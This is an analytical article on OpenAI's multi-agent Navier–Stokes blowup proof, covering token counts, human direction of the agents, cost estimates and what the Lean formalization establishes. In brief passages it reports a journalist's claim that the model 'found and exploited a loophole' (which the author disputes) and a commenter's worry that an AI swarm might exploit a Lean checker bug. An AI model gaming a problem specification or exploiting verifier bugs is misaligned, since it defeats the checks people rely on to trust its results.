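OpenAI's totals leave out input tokens, which may have far outnumbered the tokens counted. A language model carries only its text from one step to the next, so whenever an agent receives a message or the result of a calculation, the model must take the agent's accumulated text as input, along with the new material.

The published total of 130 billion output tokens could leave out a substantial part of the computing, because agents also process input tokens. An agent that has accumulated 100,000 tokens and writes 1,000 at each step takes in about 100 tokens for every token it writes. At that ratio, the whole Navier–Stokes effort would have used about 13 trillion input tokens. The ratio is only an example, and developers avoid much of the repeated computation by storing intermediate results. Input tokens are also usually cheaper than output tokens.

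OpenAI's figure of 2.7 million is the number of messages the agents sent, not the number they read. A message sent to 1,000 agents counts once, just like a message sent to one, but it gives the group 1,000 times as much to read. Two systems with the same message count could therefore spread very different amounts of information.

### The 17 hours in Lean

The 17 hours that GPT-6 Astra needed for the Lean version are also elapsed time. Cook compares them with an old rule of thumb that a person needs 40 hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. Assuming a research paper takes 20 times as much effort per page, Cook estimates that OpenAI's 166 pages would take 132,800 person-hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. Cook concludes that AI has reduced the effort about 10,000-fold.

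Dividing 132,800 by 17 does give a number close to that, about 7,800, but it compares hours of labor with hours on the clock. OpenAI has not said how many copies of GPT-6 Astra worked on the formalization. If there were 1,000, they put in 17,000 agent-hours, and the hours worked would have fallen only about eightfold. The cost might still have fallen much further, since an hour of an agent's time can be far cheaper than an hour of a mathematician's. The factor of 20 is also a guess.

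The 17 hours may not cover everything in the public Lean files, which also include the Euler proof. OpenAI gives no separate time for formalizing it, and that work could have begun as soon as the Euler agents finished, while other agents were still searching for the Navier–Stokes proof.

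## How much of the work people directed

OpenAI gives figures for its agents' messages, tokens and hours, but not for the work its own staff put into the run, so the press has had to guess. Smithsonian Magazine writes that the agents worked "largely autonomously", while Quanta Magazine calls them autonomous and says in the same sentence that OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. Both descriptions can be right, because "autonomous" has several meanings.

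### Three meanings of "autonomous"

- Authorship: no human wrote any of the mathematics. Every new idea and argument in the proof came from the agents.
- Direction: no human chose the problem, the version of it to attack or the approach to take.
- Non-intervention: no human stepped in after launch. Nobody gave the agents new information, instructions or resources before they finished.

A doctoral student who proves a theorem that an adviser suggested is the author of the proof but did not fully direct the work. A chess program plays in a tournament without human intervention, although people decided that it should play chess.

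OpenAI describes at least eight decisions that shaped the run, and presents each as something its staff did.

| Decision by OpenAI's staff | When | Who supplied the content |
|---|---|---|
| Try every open Millennium problem and a few others | September 1 | Mathematicians, who had posed the problems |
| Suggest A and B to some groups, C and D to others | Probably at launch | Fefferman's official statement; Codex may have worded the prompts |
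| Add "easier" problems, including Euler | Not stated | Staff, who picked them from known questions |
| Move agents to Navier–Stokes | After the Euler solution | Nobody; the move added agents, not ideas |
| Put the Euler solution in the prompts | After the Euler solution | The agents that had found it |
| Ask for diverse approaches | Not stated | The agents, as far as OpenAI says |
| Consolidate the groups' findings | "After some time" | The agents; Codex selected and combined their findings |
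| Switch to a further trained model | During the run | OpenAI's training, which changed the model and not the prompts |

The run probably meets the authorship test. OpenAI says its system produced the proof and that the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. Nobody involved has claimed that a staff member wrote a lemma. But the prompts could also have contained suggestions from mathematicians. OpenAI adds that the milestone "represents substantial work by mathematicians and AI researchers", which could refer to help during the run or only to the years of work that led to the model.

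People directed part of the work. OpenAI staff chose the problem because of a rumor about a rival. "We were curious if ours could do it too," chief executive Sam Altman said, according to Axios. Staff also told each group of agents which version of the problem to try. Even a brief suggestion to try statement C meant that a group didn't have to notice for itself that the official problem allows an outside force.

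In OpenAI's defense, its staff covered all four versions, so they didn't need to know which was true. This defense is weaker for the later part of the run, because once the Euler equations had turned out to break down, it would have been natural to send most of the extra agents to the groups looking for a breakdown in Navier–Stokes. OpenAI doesn't say how it divided them. The agents themselves seem to have made the finer choices, such as the shrinking vortex and the pulses around it.

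The run clearly fails the non-intervention test because staff changed the agents' prompts, their numbers and the model they ran on after launch. It is unclear how long the successful group worked after its last new prompt. If it worked for a day and a half, the agents did a great deal unaided, but if it worked for only two hours, the last prompt may have contained most of the answer, even if other agents had supplied every idea in it.

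### What OpenAI told Buckmaster and Alpöge

OpenAI first described the run two days before the announcement, in much simpler terms. On the afternoon of Sunday, September 6, Sébastien Bubeck and another OpenAI mathematician spoke with Buckmaster twice. By Buckmaster's account, they showed him a prompt and told him that the model had simply been given the problem statement. Bubeck had told Alpöge, who was not on the calls, that the work had used "very little human input".

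Buckmaster says this picture changed during the conversation, as colleagues sent Bubeck corrections over an internal chat. A whole team had been working on the problem, and this was one of several things they had tried. They had started with the unforced version and had first given the model easier problems, including Euler. Someone had also prompted Codex to produce the prompt that Buckmaster had seen.

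This is one side's account of a heated conversation, and Quanta reported at the time that the parties described it differently. But OpenAI's announcement confirms much of what Buckmaster says he learned by the end, including the easier problems, the several versions and the use of Codex. The earlier description, of a model that simply received the problem, doesn't fit OpenAI's account.

Buckmaster's account also raises the question of whether OpenAI began with the unforced version. OpenAI writes that it gave the forced and unforced versions to separate groups, but does not say that the groups started together. If the work began with the unforced version, someone later decided to start on the forced one, and that decision led to the proof. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up his and Alpöge's method after hearing of their progress. According to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough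 amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck denied at a press briefing that their work had any influence.

Bubeck's phrase may be accurate about how much people wrote. If the staff had written 100,000 words of prompts, about the length of a novel, they would have written roughly one token for every million the agents wrote on Navier–Stokes. But the amount of text is a poor measure of how much people directed the work, since one sentence telling the agents to switch approaches could redirect billions of tokens of work.

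The prompt that Codex wrote is also hard to classify, because neither Buckmaster nor OpenAI has described what it contained. Someone may have typed a single line and let Codex turn it into clear instructions, in which case the human contribution was tiny. Or a mathematician may have gone back and forth with Codex over what to include. Codex could even have added mathematics by itself, such as a summary of earlier work on forced fluids, and the agents would then have started with a hint that no person wrote.

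Metz reports that Dan Roberts compared the researchers to a bumblebee, which suggests a role somewhere between "very little human input" and steering the work. A bee carries pollen it didn't make, which fits the claim that the agents wrote the mathematics. But it also chooses which flowers to visit, and many plants would produce no seed without those visits, so even this modest comparison implies that people were necessary to the process.

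### The argument that the system worked autonomously

One can accept all eight decisions and still argue that the system solved the problem autonomously. The argument might go like this:

1. The agents produced all the new mathematics in the proof.
2. The choices people made about problems and versions gave the agents no knowledge of the answer.
3. During the run, people only passed on the agents' own findings and supplied more computing power and a better model.
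4. Setting a task, passing on messages and supplying resources is not the same as doing the task.

Therefore the system solved the problem autonomously.

The proof follows a strategy by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and outsiders have not seen the agents' working. A critic can cite both facts against the claim about new mathematics. Mathematicians often build on published papers and still get credit for what they add, so the missing evidence is the bigger problem, though later results make it less worrying. OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, posted on September 21, that the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI released 372 results from an internal model in October, almost all of which came from a single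 agent and a single prompt. A model that can do this doesn't need a person to write its lemmas. But Navier–Stokes is harder than most of these problems, so the comparison supports the premise without proving it.

Buckmaster argues that a model given only the problem statement would not arrive at the forced version in a few days, because almost nobody else was working on it. This is a reason to doubt that people's choices were neutral. The best reply is that Fefferman's statement lists the forced versions as C and D, so anyone who sets out to cover every version will include them. That seems right about the launch. But even if the staff didn't know the answer, they had expert knowledge of where to look. They knew that Euler was a sensible problem to try alongside Navier–Stokes, and they recognized what its solution meant for the larger problem.

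Whether people "only passed on" findings is harder to judge, because it is unclear how far the staff, rather than Codex, chose which ideas to share. Recognizing the few ideas that matter can be a large part of solving a problem. Codex is an AI agent, so its choices could count as the system's own, but that depends on what the staff asked it to do. A request such as "summarize the best findings of each group" would leave the judgment to Codex, while "develop the shrinking vortex and drop everything else" would mean that a person had already seen the way forward.

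In the last premise, the task is writing the proof. But research also involves deciding what to work on and when to give up, and OpenAI's staff did both when they took agents off the other Millennium problems. The head of a laboratory makes such decisions too, and people still say that the student proved the theorem. This comparison is a good argument for crediting the agents with the proof, but it also implies that OpenAI's staff supervised them.

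So the argument shows, at most, that the agents wrote the proof. As far as anyone can tell, they did, and people managed the project. OpenAI could test how much the management mattered by repeating the run with the same starting prompts and no human intervention, but it has not reported doing so. The October results suggest that the model needs no management for many problems, but they don't show that it could have solved this one without it.

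### The prompts remain unpublished

The prompts would settle several of these questions. Buckmaster describes seeing one. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of the prompts but doesn't say whether either accepted, and it does not appear to have published the Navier–Stokes prompts since.

The day after the announcement, Woit's *A Modest Proposal* (2026) called on mathematicians to borrow a rule from experimental science, under which anyone who uses AI agents to get a result must explain in detail how they did it. For Navier–Stokes, that would mean publishing the agents used, their training data, the prompts and the dates. Woit, of Columbia University, argues that this would let others adopt the methods, help resolve questions of priority, and distinguish results that come from telling an agent to "solve problem X" from those that depend on original human work.

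One commenter on Woit's post objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to explain where their ideas come from. A computer-checked proof is already easier to verify than most. Woit replied that the aim was for mathematicians to understand the new tools and decide how to deal with them, not to make the result reproducible. The reply is convincing here because OpenAI presented the result as evidence of what its models can do. Without the prompts, readers can check the theorem but can't tell how much of the achievement is the model's.

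On September 29 AGMAI, a group of mathematicians whom OpenAI had consulted, made a similar request. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community, recommends that laboratories publish each result with the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's chain of thought, the time taken and the estimated cost. OpenAI has given the time and a rough cost for the Navier–Stokes proof. It has described the model but not named it, and has not released the prompts or a summary of the reasoning.

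AGMAI also wants laboratories to document how they came to use AI on a particular problem. OpenAI partly did this by describing the rumor and the decision to move agents after the Euler result. The group asks laboratories that release many results at once to report how many comparable problems their models failed to solve. A similar count would be hard to interpret for the September run, because staff moved agents off the other Millennium problems before it was clear whether the agents would have solved them.

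OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice for its October release. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists the details the company was adding, including ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on the problems attempted. The list doesn't mention prompts, and the details concern the October results rather than Navier–Stokes. Prompts would also reveal less about those results, since almost all of them needed only one. The Navier–Stokes run had many groups and at least one round of follow-up prompts. The only prompt from that run that an outsider is known to have seen is the one OpenAI showed Buckmaster.

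## What the computing cost, and why published figures differ

OpenAI has said only that the run cost millions of dollars, and nobody outside the company appears to have seen a bill. Outside estimates range from $15 million to more than $40 million, mostly because people have counted different tokens and used different prices per token.

The cost matters to other researchers. Axios asks what happens when a company that sells scientists their AI tools can also use far greater resources to compete with them. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, suggests that just knowing an unpublished solution exists might now lead others to spend millions of dollars trying to reach it first. Many more companies could afford to do so at $3 million than at $40 million.

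### What "cost" can mean

People use the word for at least four different amounts:

- Running cost: what OpenAI paid for the chips, electricity and data-center space that the agents used.
- List price: what a customer would have paid OpenAI for the same tokens.
- Opportunity cost: what the chips would have earned or achieved if the agents hadn't been using them.
- Full cost: the running cost plus a share of what it cost to train the model.

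The list price, the running cost and the opportunity cost can differ widely. The running cost is probably below the list price, because a company has to sell tokens for more than they cost to generate if it is to cover its other expenses. The opportunity cost could be close to zero if the chips would otherwise have been idle, or well above the running cost if customers were waiting to use them.

### What OpenAI's staff have said

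On the day of the announcement, OpenAI executives told reporters on a call that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios. In Quanta Magazine, Sébastien Bubeck puts the cost at several million. Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, calls the run a "very expensive process" in Metz's report, but adds that running costs tend to fall as companies make their systems more efficient.

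Quanta describes Bubeck's estimate of "millions of dollars" as the computational cost. That most naturally means what OpenAI paid to run the chips, but the estimate could also be based on list prices, which OpenAI has used in a similar case. In August, OpenAI put the cost of ten earlier proofs at under $2,000 each, as Willison reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). It used the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, although an internal version of Astra had produced the proofs. OpenAI has since listed GPT-5.6 Sol's output at $20 per million tokens. At that price, the 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $2.6 million, which also fits Bubeck's estimate.

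It is also unclear whether Bubeck's estimate covers only Navier–Stokes. Axios links the executives' figure to solving that problem, while Quanta gives Bubeck's estimate right after the number of messages for all the problems together. A total of $5 million would be about $38 per million output tokens if it covered only Navier–Stokes, and about $17 if it covered all the problems.

Metz writes that the run probably cost millions because the chips need enormous amounts of electricity. Electricity can only have been a small part of the cost. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, $5 million buys 62.5 million kilowatt-hours. Using that in 88 hours would take about 710 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station, or 71 kilowatts for each of 10,000 agents. A server with eight AI chips draws around 10 kilowatts and can run several agents at once. Most of the money goes into the chips, which are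 expensive and fall behind newer ones within a few years.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have given a more exact figure since September, and Epoch AI, a research group that often estimates computing costs, doesn't appear to have published one for this run. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026), published a month after the announcement, relies partly on Henry Yin, an investor who had discussed the run on the podcast *Late Talk*. The article repeats OpenAI's figure of 130 billion tokens but gives no cost.

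### Where the outside estimates come from

The internal model has no public price, so outsiders have to use another model's price to estimate the cost. The obvious choice is GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI still charged a standard rate of $50 per million output tokens in November, according to its *Flagship models* price list.

Willison's estimate of $15 million is the easiest to reproduce. He multiplied the 300 billion output tokens used for all problems by a price of $50 per million tokens, and warned that the internal model's cost structure is unknown. At the same price, the output tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

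Others have since repeated the $15 million as the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof, which more than doubles the estimate for that problem. The mistake is easy to make because Willison's post has the title of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, and his calculation comes right after a quotation that contains both token totals. Anyone who copies the amount without the words "300 billion output tokens" will probably attach it to the problem in the title.

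The larger total, $15 million, is the better estimate of what OpenAI risked, at list prices, to get at least one major result, because it didn't know on September 1 which problem its agents would solve. A company that wanted to repeat this on another problem would also have to pay for the failed attempts. In August, Willison raised this point about the ten proofs, noting that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

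The Euler result was much cheaper. If its 100 agents wrote at the same average speed as the Navier–Stokes agents, their output would have sold for about $35,000 to $85,000.

Another figure in circulation, $22.5 million for all problems, implies a price of $75 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges that price for GPT-6 Astra when a request contains more than 272,000 input tokens, and $50 otherwise. Amazon, which also sells access to the model, lists the same two prices.

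The surcharge makes sense for agents with long working notes, but applying it to the output alone is hard to justify. It applies only when the model reads more than 272,000 tokens in a request, and OpenAI charges for those tokens too, at double the usual rate. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens in such a request, the output costs 75 cents and the input costs at least another 54 cents, even if OpenAI has all of it in storage and charges its lowest price. If every request were like this, the total for all problems would be about $39 million rather than $22.5 million.

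The highest estimate, more than $40 million, is in the headline of Latent Space's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AINews. The headline puts that figure next to the 130 billion tokens, which implies a cost of more than $300 per million tokens. The newsletter gives no calculation for the estimate and lists the compute budget among the details missing from the posts it had collected.

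OpenAI's November price list includes a $300 rate for GPT-6 Astra, apparently for its fastest service. At that rate, the output for Navier–Stokes would cost $39 million, just short of the headline figure. But the most expensive option on OpenAI's page for the model is a fast mode at twice the standard rate, so it is unclear whether customers could buy the $300 service when Latent Space published its estimate. Latent Space may instead have assumed that a model "significantly more capable" than Astra would cost about six times as much.

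| Estimate | Problems covered | Implied price per million output tokens | Likely basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.5 million | Navier–Stokes | $50 | GPT-6 Astra's standard price |
| $15 million (Willison) | All | $50 | GPT-6 Astra's standard price |
| $22.5 million | All | $75 | GPT-6 Astra's price with long prompts |
| More than $40 million (Latent Space) | Navier–Stokes | More than $300 | Not explained |

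The first two rows use the same price and differ only in which tokens they cover. The $22.5 million figure also assumes a different prompt length. Only the last row requires a much more expensive model or service, or a great deal of input.

### What the input could add

All these estimates multiply output tokens by a price and leave out what the agents read. A customer pays for both. OpenAI works out a charge by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's price and adding the results:

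cost = (new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) ÷ 1,000,000

For GPT-6 Astra, new input costs $10 per million tokens, or $12.50 if OpenAI also stores the intermediate results for reuse. Cached input, which is text whose intermediate results OpenAI stored at an earlier step, costs $1 per million tokens.

A full estimate needs assumptions about the input. This one assumes that at each step an agent reads 100,000 tokens, 95,000 of them cached, and writes 1,000. The 5,000 new input tokens are what the agent wrote in the previous step, plus messages, web pages and program results. At 1,000 output tokens a step, 130 billion output tokens take 130 million steps.

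| Tokens in each step | Price per million | Cost of one step | Cost of 130 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95,000 cached input | $1.00 | 9.5 cents | $12.4 million |
| 5,000 new input, stored for reuse | $12.50 | 6.25 cents | $8.1 million |
| 1,000 output | $50.00 | 5 cents | $6.5 million |
| Total | | 20.75 cents | $27.0 million |

On these assumptions, input makes up about three-quarters of the bill. Without a cache, the same work would cost $136.5 million.

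The estimated cost depends heavily on how much an agent writes before it reads again. An agent working on mathematics may reason at length before it sends a message or runs a program. If it writes 10,000 tokens at each step, and 14,000 of the 100,000 tokens it reads are new, the total falls to about $9.9 million. At Astra's standard prices, Navier–Stokes would have cost at least $6.5 million even if the agents had read nothing.

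One real bill gives an idea of how much large groups of agents read. PC Gamer's *The creator of OpenClaw used $1,300,000+ of OpenAI tokens in 30 days* describes a month in which the programmer Peter Steinberger, with a team of three, ran around 100 copies of Codex. The copies used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, and the dashboard showed a cost of $1,305,088.81. The average was about 79,000 tokens per request and only $2.16 per million tokens.

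The average price could be that low only if nearly all the tokens were input. Most of the work used GPT-5.5, and OpenAI lists output from a specialized version of that model at $25 per million tokens. At that price, output could have made up at most 9% of the tokens, even if the input had been free. So Steinberger's agents probably read at least ten tokens for each one they wrote. Those agents were programming, which involves reading a lot of existing code, so the ratio of input to output could have been lower for the Navier–Stokes proof.

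The same example shows how much a bill can vary for reasons that have little to do with the work. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* gives $300,000 as an optimized cost for the same agents, less than a quarter of the dashboard figure.

A customer would also pay for the computers that ran the agents' programs. OpenAI charges between 3 cents and $1.92 per computer for 20 minutes, depending on memory. If each of 10,000 agents had kept one for 88 hours, the total would have been about $79,000 for the smallest size and $5.1 million for the largest. Most agents probably didn't need the largest size the whole time, but the numerical tests could conceivably have cost a few million dollars.

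Brown's remark about falling costs is already true of list prices. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens and 40 cents per million cached input tokens. At those prices, the worked example would cost $16.6 million instead of $27 million. Most of the saving comes from cheaper cached input, which an estimate based only on output tokens would leave out.

### Whether $40 million could be right

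Even Latent Space's figure of $40 million is possible as a list price if the agents read enough input. At GPT-6 Astra's standard rates, they would have had to read about 260 cached tokens for each token they wrote, which could happen if they had very long notes and wrote only a little at each step. The figure would also be compatible with Bubeck's estimate, since a customer might pay that much for computing that costs OpenAI several million to provide.

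If Latent Space meant the running cost, the two estimates conflict, and Bubeck's deserves more trust because he works for the company that paid the bill, while Latent Space doesn't explain its number. OpenAI may want its achievement to look affordable, but Bubeck would have had to give a figure several times too low for $40 million to be right.

A calculation from chips rather than tokens would be a useful check. Vercel, which provides access to AI models, lists GPT-6 Astra at 47 tokens per second. At that speed, an agent would need about 77 hours of uninterrupted writing to produce 13 million tokens, the average per agent for Navier–Stokes. That would fit into 88 hours, but not into the roughly 38 hours after the Euler result. If most of the writing happened in those 38 hours, either more than 10,000 agents contributed or the internal model ran about twice as fast as the public Astra.

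Speed affects the cost because a chip can usually generate each agent's output faster if it serves fewer agents at once. OpenAI charges customers double for Astra's fast mode. At that rate, the output for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $13 million.

Vercel's number is the speed of a single conversation, though, and one chip or group of chips serves many conversations at once. Calculating the number of chips would require knowing how many agents each chip or group could serve, which OpenAI hasn't published for either model.

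An open model can give a very rough idea of the computing involved. Latent Space reports a test by the developers of vLLM, a free program for running language models. They ran the model GLM 5.3 on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, with room for up to a million tokens of text. The server could handle 5 or 6 requests at once with an ordinary method of managing memory, and 19 to 25 with a new one.

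If each agent counts as one request, 10,000 agents would need between 3,200 and 16,000 chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, running them would cost $0.8 million to $4.2 million for 88 hours, or $0.4 million to $1.8 million for 38 hours.

The estimate could be too low, since OpenAI's model may be much larger than GLM 5.3 and need more chips per agent. It could also be too high, since the agents may not have needed room for a million tokens, and OpenAI may have used newer chips that do more for the same money. Still, several million dollars seems plausible for a group of this size. For running costs to reach $40 million, each agent would have needed nearly ten times the chip time at the top of this range.

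### What else the chips could have done

OpenAI could in principle have sold the agents' computing time to customers. If it had more customers than it could serve that week, it might have given up income close to the list price. But computing time is worth less when demand is low, and OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra at half price to customers willing to wait for their answers, so that it can use chips at quieter times. At that price, the output for Navier–Stokes would have brought in about $3.3 million, plus whatever customers paid for input.

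There is no good evidence that the run took capacity from paying users. Latent Space mentions a poster's joke that ChatGPT had become slow because OpenAI needed the chips for Navier–Stokes, and calls this pure conjecture. OpenAI may have used chips already set aside for research, in which case it gave up other experiments instead of income.

When OpenAI moved agents off the other Millennium problems, it also reduced its chance of solving one of them that week. This opportunity cost has no obvious price.

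### The cost of training the model

None of the published estimates includes training, and the work that made the run possible began well before August 28. Latent Space quotes Ethan Knight, whose account it describes as affiliated with OpenAI, as saying the company had spent the past year training models to collaborate through "multiagent RL". This is reinforcement learning in which several agents attempt a task together, so training can reward useful teamwork as well as good individual answers.

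Yin gives a similar account of the training in Cole's article, saying that OpenAI gave the agents basic communication tools and taught the model when to send a message, ask for help or change course. Cole doesn't explain how Yin, an outside investor, knows this, so Knight's statement is the better evidence.

OpenAI has used the same model for many other problems and would presumably have trained it anyway, so it would be wrong to charge all this training to one proof. A common approach is to spread the cost over everything the model produces. Suppose, for example, that training cost $1 billion and the model generates 100 trillion output tokens before OpenAI retires it. Each million tokens then accounts for $10 of the training cost, and the share for Navier–Stokes is $1.3 million. If the model generates only 10 trillion tokens, the share rises to $13 million, which is more than any plausible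 reading of "several million" for the run itself.

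## What the Lean check establishes

The agents produced a long argument in English and mathematical notation. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one behind the agents, then spent 17 hours turning it into Lean code that a computer could check. Readers can therefore believe the theorem without trusting OpenAI, but they still need to know that the theorem in the code is the one in the official problem. Some specialists also think the official problem is the wrong question.

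### From the written proof to the code

OpenAI's repository builds on Mathlib, a large free library that covers standard material such as derivatives and integrals. A formal proof breaks the argument into steps small enough for Lean to check. When a step fails, Lean reports where, and the writer tries again. A language model can repeat this process much faster than a person can.

Much of the work in Lean goes into steps that a paper can cover quickly. For example, OpenAI carries out the construction for viscosity 1 and rescales it for every other viscosity ν. If u, p and f solve the equations at viscosity 1, then √ν u(x/√ν, t), ν p(x/√ν, t) and √ν f(x/√ν, t) solve them at viscosity ν. A mathematician can confirm this in a minute, because every term gains a factor of √ν. In Lean, the author has to prove how each derivative changes, that the new force is still smooth and that the energy is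 still bounded.

OpenAI hasn't described how GPT-6 Astra organized the job. A commenter on Cook's post says it used Prove2Me, a tool for tracking which steps of a proof remain open, but the commenter's evidence is a line from an Anthropic announcement that was probably about a different project.

### What the kernel checks

Lean checks proofs with a program called the kernel. Everything else, including the AI that wrote the code, only produces candidate proofs for the kernel to check. A proof may rest on axioms, which are statements the kernel accepts without proof. The kernel contains nothing about fluids, so it cannot check whether the equations in the code are the Navier–Stokes equations. If the author had given the viscosity term the wrong sign, the kernel would have checked a proof about the wrong equations just as strictly.

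Proofs built on Mathlib normally need only three standard axioms, but an author can add others, including the very theorem to be proved. Lean also lets authors fill a gap in a proof with "sorry", which counts as an extra axiom. Readers can check for both because Lean can print the list of axioms the final theorem depends on. OpenAI's main description of the repository doesn't include this list, but it points to instructions for Comparator, a tool for this kind of check.

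Comparator takes a file that states the theorem without a proof and checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that theorem, using only permitted axioms. According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, Comparator can also run the proof through a second kernel, nanoda, so an invalid proof would have to pass both kernels to be accepted.

This is a reasonable precaution when AI agents write the code. In the comments on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), one reader says that bugs in Lean are rare and that a proof is more likely to be invalid because the problem statement was coded wrongly. Another thinks an unchecked AI swarm might exploit a bug. A wrongly coded statement seems the more serious worry, because a proof of it would pass every kernel.

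### The statements of C and D, clause by clause

The table compares Fefferman's official text with what OpenAI's paper and repository describe.

| Clause | Fefferman's text | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity | Positive | Every positive value |
| Starting flow in C | Smooth and incompressible; dies away, with all its derivatives, faster than any power of distance | Fluid at rest |
| Force in C | Smooth; dies away, with all its derivatives, faster than any power of distance and time | Smooth; zero outside a bounded region and a limited time |
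| What cannot exist in C | A smooth solution for all time with bounded energy | The same |
| Starting flow and force in D | Smooth and periodic in space; the force dies away fast in time | Smooth and periodic; made from copies of the example for C |
| What cannot exist in D | A smooth periodic solution for all time | A smooth solution for all time on the periodic domain |

In OpenAI's example for C, the fluid starts at rest and the force is zero outside a bounded region, so the initial data and the force both die away faster than C requires. The repository's summary of C mentions smooth initial data and a smooth force, but not that either dies away.

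Without that condition, C would be trivial. If all the fluid in space starts out moving at one meter per second in the same direction, its energy is infinite from the beginning. No solution with bounded energy can start that way, so this example alone would establish "breakdown". An auditor therefore has to look for the condition in the Lean statement itself, because the summary omits it.

In D, the pressure needs similar care. If it doesn't have to repeat from one cube to the next, it can slope steadily in one direction and push the whole fluid sideways while the velocity stays periodic. The fluid would then drift relative to the force and might not blow up. In C, the limit on energy rules out this drift.

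Mistakes of this kind happen. In January 2026, Tomas Skrivan wrote on the forum Lean Zulip (2026) that an earlier formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which someone had used for a claimed solution, seemed wrong. Skrivan noted, for example, that its definition of a solution included a time T that was a real number. Real numbers are finite, so this is an odd way to describe a solution that should last forever.

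### Who has checked it outside OpenAI

No outside group appears to have published an audit of the files or a report of rebuilding them. Some people have surely run the build, since it takes two commands. A useful audit would also list the axioms, recheck the proofs with a second kernel and compare the statements with Fefferman's line by line.

Mathematicians have published more about the written proof. Lei and Ren reworked the construction of the vortex and added a new model to explain its inner core more clearly. They say they made no original mathematical contribution, but they would probably have needed to if this part of OpenAI's paper had a serious gap. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol took the properties of the flow from OpenAI's paper and say they did not verify the construction.

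*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026), the main published criticism of the formalization, argues that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Part of the argument is a general theorem that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in a precise sense, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop). Hansen concludes that a Lean proof produced by AI may give no confidence in the original text.

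The general theorem rules out a method that would work on every text, but it doesn't prevent anyone from translating a particular proof correctly. Similarly, programmers often show that a particular program stops, although no method can do this for all programs.

The specific charge about Navier–Stokes matters more. If the Lean proof proves the same theorem by a different argument, the theorem is just as certain, but the check is no longer evidence that the paper's argument is right. It could also change how credit is divided within OpenAI's system, because if GPT-6 Astra had to repair steps during the formalization, the agents' proof was still incomplete at the 88-hour mark. OpenAI hasn't said whether the formalization exposed any errors.

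### What the files can show about the run

The Lean proof would be equally valid however it was found, so it provides no evidence for the 88 hours, the number of agents or the absence of human ideas. The Next Web similarly points out that anyone can check the mathematics, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect where the ideas came from. In the newsletter issue *No. 025*, Torres (2026) quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz, who argues that Lean verification cannot by itself settle credit or show that the discovery process was fair.

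This also works in OpenAI's favor, since doubts about its account, however justified, don't weaken the theorem.

OpenAI's Lean files show that the company had a complete proof by September 8, though they can't show how much of it existed on August 31. Computational Complexity observes that mathematicians have started to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people can follow.

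### Whether OpenAI solved the wrong problem

Two weeks after the announcement, Howlett reported that most experts think of the Navier–Stokes problem as one without an external force. They want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but "the most important problem" was still unsolved.

The simplest reply is that C and D explicitly allow a force. Fefferman, who wrote them, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". Diego Córdoba, whose work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa underlies the approach, says that every known fluid is subject to some external force.

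Howlett also writes that the language model found and exploited a loophole. But OpenAI had suggested C and D to some of its groups, so those agents were working on a question they had been given. If relying on a force was a way of avoiding the real question, OpenAI's staff and whoever wrote the official problem share the responsibility.

Córdoba's point is a good defense of forces in general, but it does less for this one. Gravity, the most familiar example, could never have set OpenAI's fluid moving. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) proves that a fluid at rest needs a nonconservative force to move at all. The argument uses the balance of energy:

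d/dt (½∫|u|² dx) + ν∫|∇u|² dx = ∫f · u dx

The first term is the rate at which kinetic energy changes, the second is the rate at which friction removes it, and the right-hand side is the power that the force supplies. A conservative force, such as gravity, is the gradient of a potential. Such a force supplies no net power to an incompressible fluid of constant density that is at rest far away. A fluid that starts with no energy therefore gains none and stays at rest.

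The same paper shows that the force needn't be unique. One can add a small, smooth, incompressible disturbance away from the singular point of a flow that blows up, then calculate the slightly different force that the new flow requires. But because each force is calculated for a particular flow, this doesn't show that the blowup would survive a small accidental change to the force.

Without the force, OpenAI's fluid would stay at rest. Constantin and colleagues showed that flows of OpenAI's type also can't blow up if the force stirs the fluid for a while and then stops before the blowup. Without a force near the singular point, the flow there would be analytic at each moment before the blowup, so the perfect symmetry of its core would extend to the surrounding fluid. That symmetry would rule out the pulses, which vary around the ring, and a fully symmetric flow with these growth rates stays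 smooth.

Howlett takes this to mean that OpenAI's method can never solve the unforced problem, but the theorem is slightly narrower. It assumes either an exactly symmetric core or a limit on how rough the asymmetric part of the flow becomes, and a modified design might satisfy neither condition. Still, the objection was fair in September, because OpenAI had solved the official problem while the one most specialists cared about remained open.

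### The prize

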